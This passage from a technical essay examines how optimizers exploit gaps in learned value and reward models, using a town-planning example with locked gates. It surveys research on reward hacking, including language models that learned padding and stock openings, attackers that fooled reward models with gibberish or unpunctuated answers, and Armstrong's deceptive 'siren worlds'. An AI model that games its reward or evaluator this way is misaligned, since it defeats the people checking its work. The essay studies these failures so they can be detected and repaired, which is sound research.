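Suppose that 0.1% of the towns in the data have locked gates, and that the value model overrates these by 6 points but scores all others correctly. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.001 × 36) = 0.19, which looks excellent. The effect on the optimizer's towns depends on how many of them are locked:

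| Locked share of the optimizer's towns | C | Limit on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 250 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Every row uses the same data and value model but a different optimizer, so nobody can compute C from the queries alone. If the data contain no locked towns and the optimizer produces any, C is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

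Covering all 32 cells equally limits C as long as the gates stay open. An optimizer that always produces the same cell then has C = 32, so it can magnify the root-mean-square error at most √32 ≈ 5.7 times. Covering chosen dimensions therefore limits how much an optimizer can magnify errors within those dimensions. But if the same optimizer locks the gates, C becomes infinite, even though the five factors haven't changed.

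*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives a related condition for outcomes represented by features. Its coverage coefficient is finite only if the pool spans every feature direction that the optimal system uses. If the features are only the five factors, this check will miss the gates, just as a D-optimal design does.

For some purposes, the data need to cover only one good system. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) distinguishes methods that need a small C for a single good system from those that need it for every system training could produce. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, is in the second group. A cautious method avoids futures with little data, so it is less likely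 to favor a rare future that is overrated. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes a similar distinction, proving that methods like DPO need full coverage, whereas reinforcement learning that keeps generating new outputs can work with partial coverage.

If even the best system's ratio is infinite, caution can only prevent harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that no algorithm can then guarantee an improvement on the system that produced the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the ratio depends on an optimal system that nobody knows yet, so nobody can check the ratio exactly.

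Because coverage depends on the optimizer, a value model that worked well with one system may fail with another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies such failures when developers reuse a learned reward to train a new system from scratch. Developers can partly correct for shifts in the system's outputs during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly refits the reward model, giving more weight to judged answers that the current system would be likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot supply a judgement for a town that nobody judged.

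### Low average error and large losses

Huang and colleagues prove how badly an optimizer can do with a value model that is accurate on average. They study best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any outcome at most N times as common as before, so C is at most N. Regret is how far the result falls short of what a good comparison system would achieve. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-N is at most

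C* / N + √N × ε

where C* is the comparison system's coverage coefficient and ε is the root-mean-square error on ordinary candidates. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger draw is more likely to contain something good. The second term grows because a larger draw is also more likely to contain something the value model overrates.

Huang and colleagues show that the second term can reflect real regret, not just a weakness of the proof. For any small ε, they construct cases in which the regret grows like √N × ε. With an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a search through 10,000 candidates could have a regret as large as the whole scale. They also prove that no method that samples candidates and scores them can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √C* × ε. In their experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N first rose with N and then fell.

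Sriraman and Block (2026) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, meaning how often the chosen answer beats one from the original system, and prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen. A very large N still selects overrated answers, though they offer a variant that prevents this. Win rate suits chatbots, but it doesn't measure how bad a loss is. A system that produced a slightly better future 99 times and a catastrophe once would have a win rate of 99%. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small error in pairwise comparisons doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward.

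An optimizer can also turn a small mistake into a large loss by staying where the mistake is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can remain at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for what it leads to, or move on to a terminal goal worth M. After reaching the terminal goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal M/20. Staying at the instrumental goal forever therefore earns the highest average proxy reward, so the agent never reaches the terminal goal. A value model could similarly treat wealth as good in itself if people rated wealthy towns highly and their judgements never separated wealth from what residents did with it.

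Averages can hide rare but important cases during training too. If a proxy differs from the true goal in one training situation in a thousand, a system that follows the proxy loses at most a thousandth of the possible reward on average, and training may not remove such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave such a system in place, while training to minimize the largest expected regret cannot. This is a good reason not to weight queries by how common a future is. The training situations must still include some where the proxy and the true goal differ.

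Overoptimization may waste effort without making anything worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a language model for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average, until many reached the length limit. The added length evidently didn't use up anything that the true reward measured. The budget example is worse because every unit of a or b must be taken from something else.

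### Futures that nobody thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a less mathematical version of the argument. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a programmer who gives an AI a goal because the highest-scoring options the programmer can think of are all pleasant. But an option the programmer has not thought of scores higher and is not pleasant. If the goal is to maximize the number of smiles, the programmer may imagine the AI making people happy, while the actual maximum is to turn all available matter into "tiny molecular smileyfaces".

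*Unforeseen maximum* also gives a real example. In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data, which he expected to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would gain more by building devices that showed it encrypted streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the key, since data that had looked random would become easy to compress. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* treats this as a case of mistaking a good policy for the highest-scoring one. Nobody built Schmidhuber's AI, so the example shows only that an expert can overlook an option that another person spots within minutes. That is still a concern for scenario matrices, because groups of people choose the factors by thinking of what might matter.

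Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, applied a similar argument to searches through whole futures. A siren world is a future that someone, perhaps a deceptive AI, has designed to look wonderful in every respect people will check and to be terrible otherwise. A marketing world looks just as good, though nobody designed it to deceive, because the search selects for futures that look good. A panel that must approve the highest-scoring future before anyone builds it may therefore not help, since it might see only the attractive parts.

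Armstrong advises searching less hard. Suppose one future in 1,000 is acceptable and one in a million is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 5,000 futures has a 99% chance of including an acceptable one and only a 0.5% chance of including a siren or marketing world. A sample of ten million will almost certainly include a siren or marketing world, which will probably have the highest score.

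Critics fairly object that a stricter search might equally well raise the share of good futures, because nothing so far shows that terrible ones are overrepresented among the highest scorers. Armstrong's argument requires some trade-off between what people check and what they don't, which limited resources could plausibly create. If checked and unchecked qualities tended to improve together instead, a stricter search could be harmless.

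### Adding more dimensions

Adding c to the value model solves the budget example completely, and it is the right response to any dimension that someone has noticed, but it is less reassuring when other dimensions are still missing. Suppose a town has 100 attributes, a budget of 400 and a true value equal to the sum of the logarithms of all 100 attributes. The value model covers 99 of them perfectly. Reducing the last from 4 units to 1/64 frees enough resources to raise the model's score by 1.43 points, but it lowers true value by 6.57. That loss is only about 4% smaller than the 6.83 lost from the same reduction when the model omitted one attribute out of three.

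Adding dimensions works well if the omitted ones matter much less than those already listed. Planners who rank factors by importance should get some of this benefit. Adding dimensions also works if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far, for example because a law protects them.

### Staying close to judged futures

Developers can also penalize the optimizer for departing from a reference system. In RLHF, the usual penalty measures departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as an exponential tilting of the reference system:

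new probability ∝ (reference probability) × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the reference system produces locked towns 0.1% of the time, and the value model scores them one point above the rest. With β = 0.5, locked towns rise to 0.7% of the output. With β = 0.2 they reach 13%, and with β = 0.1 they reach 96%. A modest change in the penalty thus makes the difference between a rare problem and a nearly universal one.

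Huang and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half of C − 1. It makes the probability of an outcome grow in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. With β = 0.1, locked towns would make up only 1.1% of the output, though β is not on the same scale for the two penalties. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Sriraman and Block point out that ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice, but a good N can be hard to choose.

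A limit of this kind works when the reference system rarely does anything terrible. If no outcome can become more than M times as common, a disaster with probability P under the reference system has a probability of at most M × P. The drawback is that the limit also applies to excellent but rare outcomes. With M = 100, a wonderful town that the reference system produces once in a million times can appear at most once in 10,000 times.

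For chatbots, the system before reinforcement learning is a natural reference because people have seen many of its answers. Plans for 2080 have no such reference. A language model that writes plausible plans could serve as one, but the penalty would then limit only how unusual a plan's text is. A plan can read like thousands of others and still cause unprecedented harm when someone carries it out.

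### Relying on a pretrained model's knowledge

Pretrained language models are trained on a lot of text about what people value, including the freedom to leave a town. A value model built from one may therefore give a low score to locked gates even if none of the judgements it was trained on mention them. In that case, the constraint on the score comes from pretraining rather than from the judgements.

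The budget example shows how little of this knowledge can be enough. Suppose earlier training gives the value model a weight w on log₂(c), when the correct weight is 1. The optimizer then gives a and b 12/(2 + w) units each and leaves the rest for c:

| Weight on log₂(c) | Amount of c | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 4.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.09 |
| 0 | Approaches 0 | Falls without limit |

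Even with half the correct weight, the optimizer loses only 0.21 points. This is strong evidence that small gaps in a value model are not always disastrous.

It depends, however, on the value model treating a severe shortage of c as very bad. Suppose the model instead adds 0.2 points for each unit of c. Gaining the first unit of c then loses more points from a and b than it adds, so the optimizer still drives c to zero. The model correctly scores more c as better, but it doesn't reflect how bad it is to have almost none. A pretrained model is more likely to capture that severity for familiar evils such as imprisonment than for harms no one has written about.

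An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, and a network that recognizes ordinary faces well may still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. Similarly, one of Christian and colleagues' reward models ranked "Sports bra" first. This weakens the argument some people make that a value model may fill the gaps correctly if values are as learnable as human faces. Neural networks did learn to generate faces more easily than early writers on AI risk expected, but an image generator produces typical faces instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

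The text also has to mention the uncovered dimension. If the description of a locked town leaves out the gates, no amount of knowledge about freedom can lower the town's score.

### When coverage is enough

The premises can also fail only partly, and coverage then gives a limited guarantee. Assume that the value model is accurate on the covered dimensions, with z at its default. Any one of the following is enough to limit the damage:

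- **The uncovered dimensions have small effects.** If changing z alone never changes true value by more than δ, the optimizer's choice is at most 2δ worse than the best feasible future. It can be overrated by δ, and the best future can be underrated by δ. This must hold for extreme values of z, not just usual ones.
- **The optimizer cannot move z from its default.** The score then equals true value for every future the optimizer can reach. With a finite set of judged futures, the L × r limit applies, because the only remaining distances are along x.
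- **z follows x in the same way for the optimizer as in the queries.** If every judged town spends exactly 12 units, then c = 12 − a − b, and a flexible model of a and b can learn the correct peak at 4 units each. It goes wrong if the optimizer finds a way to reduce c without increasing a or b.
- **The value model's scores for other values of z are also roughly right.** If no score is off by more than ε, the optimizer's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best feasible future. Pretraining might achieve this, but a low average error on typical futures is not enough.
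- **The data contain what the optimizer produces often enough.** The average error under the optimizer is at most √C times the error on the data, provided that the data count open and locked towns as different outcomes. To estimate C, someone has to run an optimizer and examine the futures it chooses.

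## Using an optimizer to find dimensions the queries missed

Computing the coverage coefficient C requires seeing what an optimizer produces, but anyone with a value model can run an optimizer against it on paper. If the highest-scoring plan for a town has locked gates, a person reading the plan can notice them even though the matrix has no factor for gates. Policy analysts already look for scenarios in which a plan fails, while this method tests the value model.

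### Queries built by optimization

ReQueST, the 2019 method that Reddy and colleagues motivated with the trolley problem, builds its queries by optimization. It starts from a generative model, which can imagine sequences of events and estimate how probable each one is. This model can learn from recordings of random actions, so it needs no human judgements. For an imagined sequence τ with probability p(τ), ReQueST searches for the highest value of

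J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

The number λ sets how much realism counts, and J measures how useful a judgement of the sequence would be. There are four versions of J:

| The query seeks | J(τ) |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Average disagreement among four neural networks |
| High predicted reward | Sum of the reward model's scores for the events in τ |
| Low predicted reward | The same sum with a minus sign |
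| Novelty | Average distance from the sequences people have already judged |

Each network estimates the probabilities that an event is good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model averages these estimates across the networks, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results. In one experiment the weights were 1, 0 and −10, so an event with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scored −0.1.

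Disagreement is the average KL divergence between each network's estimate and the average of all four. If two networks give an event a 90% chance of being good rather than neutral and the other two give it 10%, the disagreement is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the disagreement is zero because the estimates are identical, even though each is uncertain. Disagreement is also close to zero if all four confidently make the same error. Queries chosen for high predicted reward can catch this error when every network wrongly rates an event as good, because the event gets a high score and is shown to the user.

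In every round, ReQueST makes one query of each kind, the user labels the events, and the networks retrain on all the labels so far. Reddy and colleagues tested it in three domains, with programs that gave correct labels standing in for users:

- recognizing handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test
- steering to a goal on a square map while avoiding a trap, starting from one corner in training and the opposite corner in the test
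- driving in a video game, where the system sees only images

The baselines on the map used queries about places that an agent reached during training. The agent started far from the trap and rarely reached it, so the reward model never learned about the trap. In the test, these agents started near the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's queries could cover any position. Its reward model recognized all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered one.

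Queries for high predicted reward also exposed an error in the reward model. The starting examples showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones at the goal, farther up and to the right. The model extended this pattern and predicted high reward past the goal, so the first of these queries landed in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. An agent trained on the uncorrected model would have been rewarded for overshooting the goal.

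The map experiment was a sanity check designed to favour ReQueST. When the test used the training environment's starting point, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. For the question about gates, a more serious limitation is that a position on the map has only two coordinates and the reward model receives both, so the trap was an unvisited region of covered dimensions rather than an uncovered dimension. For ReQueST to find the locked town, its generative model would have to be able to generate gates and show them to the user, even if the value model did not take them into account.

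### How realistic the queries should be

The best value of λ differed by domain. A moderate realism term worked best for handwritten digits. Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes on the map, where dropping the term was essential because a realistic sequence from the training corner would never have reached the trap. The driving game worked best under the strictest setting, in which every imagined event had to follow from the last according to the generative model. Without the realism term, the novelty query produced trajectories that headed into the white void at the edges of the game world.

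Reddy and colleagues conclude that realistic queries are more useful when training and test situations are alike and strange queries are hard to label, and that strange queries are more useful when the situations differ. There are reasons to use both kinds for futures in 2080, which may differ greatly from anything in the pool, because people find strange futures hard to judge. A sensible approach is to make queries at several levels of realism and drop the levels at which judges no longer agree on what a description means.

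### Novelty queries and reward-seeking queries

Novelty queries resemble core-set selection, and queries for high predicted reward resemble an optimizer's search, so a direct contest between them would be very informative. The ablation in the same paper comes close but doesn't provide one. It removes one kind of query at a time and keeps the other three:

| Domain | Effect of removing one kind of query |
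|---|---|
| Digits (only uncertainty and novelty in use) | Removing uncertainty hurt; removing novelty hurt at first and helped later |
| Map | Removing uncertainty hurt; removing any other kind did not |
| Driving game | Removing low predicted reward hurt most |

On the map, leaving out the queries that had exposed the false extrapolation did no harm, probably because novelty queries also went to the corners. A square has only four corners, but a town described by 100 yes/no factors has 2¹⁰⁰, and novelty alone doesn't indicate which ones an optimizer would choose. The map result is therefore probably weak evidence about the town.

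The ablation also used a different measure in each domain. For the map, it measured accuracy on positions spread evenly over the square, and for digits it measured how well the model predicted correct labels. It measured what an optimizer achieved with the reward model only in the driving game. Queries designed to find bad outcomes were the most useful there, because cars rarely left the road in the ordinary training data.

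Novelty queries had the weakness one would expect from embeddings. The digit queries were far from the judged images by the distance measure but looked like the same few digits. The driving game queries showed a parked car, which was novel only because the earlier cars had mostly been moving.

### Flaws that emerge during training

ReQueST's simulated users knew the correct answer to every query. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models fitted to real human preferences and found their flaws by training a language model with them. In one task, the language model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote a short story, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

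Their method, Dynalize, runs alongside the training:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It describes a habit as a penalty, citing examples from replies to at least two different prompts. Each round adds at most one penalty, after a check that no existing penalty covers it.
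3. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the active penalties.
4. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The training reward is then

reward = (reward model's score) − 0.5 × (number of penalties the reply triggers)

Baldo and colleagues estimated true quality using a separate benchmark for each task, with a language model as the judge. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the writing benchmark. In the table, "end" means the average over the last quarter of the 200 training steps.

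| | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at end | Reward model's score at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Training with penalties ended with a lower reward score but better benchmark results.

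Dynalize found 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in writing. The counselling penalties cover habits such as asking several questions at once, spending three or more sentences restating what the patient said, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise when nobody had asked. Without penalties, over 90% of replies at the end of training had at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

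Some habits spread to most of the outputs. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covered that opening. In the writing task, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A single "Okay" is harmless, so a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object to it. Repeating it does harm, but judging single replies can't reveal the repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore also tried scoring conversations in which the model wrote up to four replies, so that the reward model could see earlier ones. The benchmark score still fell, and some of the same habits came back. People who inspect an optimizer's towns should likewise read a batch of them side by side, because a feature that seems incidental in one plan may appear in all of them.

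The benchmark gains should be discounted somewhat, because half of the 0.45-point gain on the counselling benchmark came from one of its five grading criteria. That criterion is whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic, which is close to what the penalties target. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points each. The language model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, but two other models graded the same conversations and found gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points.

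### Retraining the reward model on the discovered flaws

The obvious next step is to collect the flaws and train the reward model to score them lower, as Baldo and colleagues did for counselling. They took unpenalized replies that scored in the original model's top quarter and paired each with a penalized reply to the same prompt. This gave about 15,000 new comparisons, which they added to the roughly 30,000 original ones to train a new reward model.

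Optimizing against the new model had the same result: the reward score rose throughout, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Dynalize found 15 penalties this time, which Baldo and colleagues fairly describe as mostly different from the first set. But at least six closely match old ones, and one has the same title, "Stacked multi-part questions", so the retraining evidently failed to remove some of the flaws it targeted. The new ones include very short sign-offs such as "Night." The first reward model had mostly favoured padding, so the correction may have pushed the second too far the other way.

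The new reward model was right on 78.61% of held-out comparisons and the old one on 78.48%, so comparing their accuracy alone would have shown almost nothing about how the two would fail.

This result comes from one retraining on one task, in which a language model classified replies as flawed or not. The preferred replies also came from those that the flawed reward model already scored highly. A repair based on new human comparisons might have lasted longer.

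The flaws are also much easier to spot than a bad future. They concern the style and content of single replies, and a reader can see them within seconds. A town plan could fail because of something that takes 40 years to develop and that the plan never mentions. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize detects only what already appears in a model's output. The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can expose unlisted flaws and that fixing one batch may not be enough, but we can't infer from it how many rounds a value model for whole futures would need.

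### Other repaired reward models

Correcting a reward model for one known flaw can push the optimizer toward a related one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also became more confident in what it said, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training with the same reward model but no length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

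A likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages caveats because they take up space, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores. Similarly, if a planner penalized locked gates, the optimizer could keep the population high by making exit permits slow and expensive.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test examples can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the testers know the true reward of every example. The proof holds the reward model, the repair and the test set fixed, and changes only the system that developers then train. The repair succeeds with one system and fails with another, but every test score stays the same. To tell these outcomes apart, testers have to run the optimizer and check both the true reward and the features that the repair did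 not target.

None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with this evidence. Twelve of them did improve the trained system by their developers' measures, which means many of these repairs may well have worked. Even a full check would rule out new problems only in the features that testers measured.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence, even though researchers had known about these biases for years. They also discovered biases toward the style of particular language models and toward the order of answers. A simple correction reduced the biases it targeted without making the reward models worse overall.

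Another option is to correct several flaws together. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained a reward model with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and a list of shortcuts. The correlations with length, tone and flattery fell almost to zero, and accuracy on a difficult benchmark was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best alternative. But someone has to list the shortcuts first and have a way to measure each one.

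The best evidence in favour of repair comes from Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to attack a reward model by writing answers that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges then compared these answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if they disagreed with the target's preference for the attacker's answer:

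| Target reward model | Success of ordinary over-optimization | Success of the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

Each target had its own weakness. The first gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

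Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to a reward model's training data as bad examples. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. After two rounds of attack and repair, the attacker no longer succeeded. Repair can therefore help, despite the result of the counselling experiment. But an attacker of this kind can find a flaw only if the second reward model doesn't share it. If neither model had learned anything about locked gates, their scores would agree and locking the gates would not help the attacker.

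Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: a system and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. That is a good reason to have people read at least some of the winners, even when language models can do it more cheaply.

### The best future in every cell

A search for the single highest score returns one town, or many versions of it. MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, instead looks for the best solution in every part of a space that the user defines. In outline, it works as follows:

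1. Divide the space into cells, and fill some of them with random candidates.
2. Pick a stored candidate and change it slightly.
3. Score the new version and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The town's matrix already provides 32 cells. The candidates would be complete plans, and the value model would score them. People would get the highest-scoring plan for each combination of the five factors, so they would have 32 varied plans to read instead of one. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method needs a great many evaluations, but here a computer would do almost all of them.

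The open and locked versions of a town belong to the same cell, so MAP-Elites keeps only the one that the value model scores higher, which is the one an optimizer would build. A DPP on the five factors could never select both versions either, but which one it selected would not depend on the value model's score.

Comparing cells can also show why the optimizer locks the gates. Suppose that 14 of the 16 winners with more than a million people have locked gates, and only one of the 16 smaller towns does. A reader would suspect that locking the gates keeps the population up. Vassiliades and Mouret observe that the best solutions from different cells tend to have a lot in common, even when the cells are far apart. Features that most winners share but ordinary plans lack are therefore a good place to look for missing factors.

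### Axes learned from judgements of similarity

MAP-Elites never adds an axis to its grid. It can produce a town with locked gates, but a person has to notice the gates and add an axis for them. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a version that learns the axes from human judgements of similarity. Its results are more diverse by people's own standards than those from axes learned without human feedback.

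People can also compare three towns at a time. Suppose A is an open town with common property, B is an open town with private property, and C is a locked town with common property, and they are otherwise identical. Most people would probably say that A is more like B than like C. But on the five factors, A is at distance 1 from B and 0 from C. No weighting of those factors can make C the more distant town, so any distance based on them will keep getting such comparisons wrong. These errors are evidence of a missing dimension, even before anyone has named it. If the distance instead uses an embedding that encodes the gates even faintly, fitting it to people's answers can strengthen that direction until it becomes an axis.

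Only the version with a learned distance can therefore reveal a new dimension by itself. The learned axis has no name, so someone still has to look at the towns at either end and work out what differs. People may also see a big difference between two towns that they value equally, such as one in the desert and one by the sea. The method can't learn about gates unless some of the comparisons include a locked town, so it helps to draw the towns from an optimizer's winners.

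*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the search did better when the learned distance predicted held-out human judgements more accurately. Researchers can use that accuracy to judge whether they have collected enough comparisons. But if all the held-out comparisons involve open towns, the learned distance could predict every judgement correctly and still ignore gates. One experiment replaced the people with a model of human similarity judgements. This saves money but limits the axes to differences the model can detect.

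### From a winning plan to a new factor

These pieces fit together in a loop:

1. Choose queries that span the matrix, and have people judge them.
2. Train the value model.
3. Run the strongest available optimizer on complete plans, and keep the best plan in each cell.
4. Have people read the winners next to ordinary plans from the same cells.
5. Find out what explains any large gap between the value model's score and people's ratings, and give it a name.
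6. Add it to the matrix as a factor, collect judgements that vary it, and return to step 2.

The plans in step 4 have to be complete. If the optimizer only chooses levels for the five factors, it returns a cell, and readers will imagine open gates just as the original panel did. A search through written descriptions will also favour plans that don't mention locked gates if any mention of them lowers the score. A separate writer could therefore answer a fixed set of questions about every winning plan, such as who can leave, who goes without, and what happens to someone who objects.

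Step 5 can include a test of the suspected cause. Suppose the value model gives a winning plan 8 out of 10 and people give it 2. If someone rewrites the plan with open gates, changing nothing else, and a new group gives it 7, the gates account for five of the six points in the gap. Another factor may explain the last point. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates a similar step for reward models. From 50 scored pairs of answers, it identified six suspected biases, including higher scores for redundant detail and prestigious language. Retraining on examples of these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias. But the tests were fixed, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument they can't show what an optimizer would find next.

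Once a factor has a name, adding it takes little extra work. Six towns are enough to cover every pair of levels for five yes/no factors, and also for up to ten, so the number of towns need not grow. If a town's value is a sum of weights, the new factor's weight can be determined with one more rating, of a locked copy of a town already in the set.

The benefit of each round can be large and still leave the optimizer dangerous. Suppose a town has 24 units of resources to divide among six attributes, its true value is the sum of their base-2 logarithms, and no attribute can fall below 1/64. The value model covers two attributes at first, and each round of the loop adds one. The optimizer reduces every uncovered attribute to 1/64 and divides the rest equally:

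| Attributes in the value model | True value of the winning town |
|---|---|
| 2 | −16.8 |
| 3 | −9.0 |
| 4 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 12.0 |

Each round improves the result by about seven points. But a poor town with just 2 units of each attribute has a true value of 6, so even with five of the six attributes covered, the residents would be better off without the optimizer. In this example, the loop helps only if it finds every attribute or if people stop the optimizer early. A less important last attribute or some knowledge from pretraining would make the result less severe.

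### When to stop looking

At some point the people running the loop have to decide that they have found enough. A simple statistical estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, can help. Suppose readers have filed 40 reports of flaws in winning plans, and sorted them by kind. Then

chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of reports)

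If six kinds of flaw have turned up only once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

This works because the next report is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 40 and set aside. The report set aside has a 6/40 chance of being a kind missing from the other 39, since six of the 40 reports are of kinds that appeared only once. The next report therefore has about the same chance of being new.

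The estimate is rough with only 40 reports. Its standard error is about 9 percentage points if four other kinds appeared exactly twice. It also depends on how people sort the reports. If they decide that two of the six single flaws are the same, that kind has appeared twice and the estimate falls to 4/40, or 10%. Such decisions are hard with the counselling penalties, for example, because several of the 20 are about explaining too much. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so the unseen 15% could be trivial or catastrophic.

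Even a crude count of discoveries over time can help show whether a search is running out of things to find. In the counselling run, Dynalize added six penalties in the first 50 training steps, then five, three and six in the next three blocks of 50, so it was clearly still finding new ones when training stopped. In the writing run, the counts were six, five, two and two, which suggests that the search was running out.

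The estimate assumes that the next report comes from the same process as the first 40, and a stronger optimizer breaks that assumption. In the earlier example, the reference system locks the gates in 0.1% of its towns, and the value model favours those towns. With a fairly strong penalty for departing from the reference system (β = 0.5), 0.7% of the optimizer's towns have locked gates, and a sample of 40 has a 74% chance of including none of them. Readers could honestly report that 15% of flaws remain unseen. If someone later weakens the penalty to β = 0.1, 96% of the towns have locked gates, a flaw that probably appeared in none of the 40 reports.

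Bukharin and colleagues' attacks show how large this difference can be. Ordinary over-optimization fooled the three reward models 18% to 24% of the time, while the trained attacker fooled them 79% to 100% of the time. An estimate based on the weaker search would have missed most of what the stronger one produced. Repairing the value model also changes the process, because the optimizer is then optimizing against a different model. The count therefore has to start again after every repair and for every stronger optimizer.

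Planners can at least measure how the share of unseen flaws changes as the search gets stronger. They could keep the best of 10 plans, then of 1,000, then of 100,000, and estimate the share separately at each level. If the share rises, an optimizer stronger than any they have tried will probably find more of them. If it stays level, that is mildly reassuring, but an optimizer with new abilities could still reach plans that no amount of sampling from the old system would have produced.
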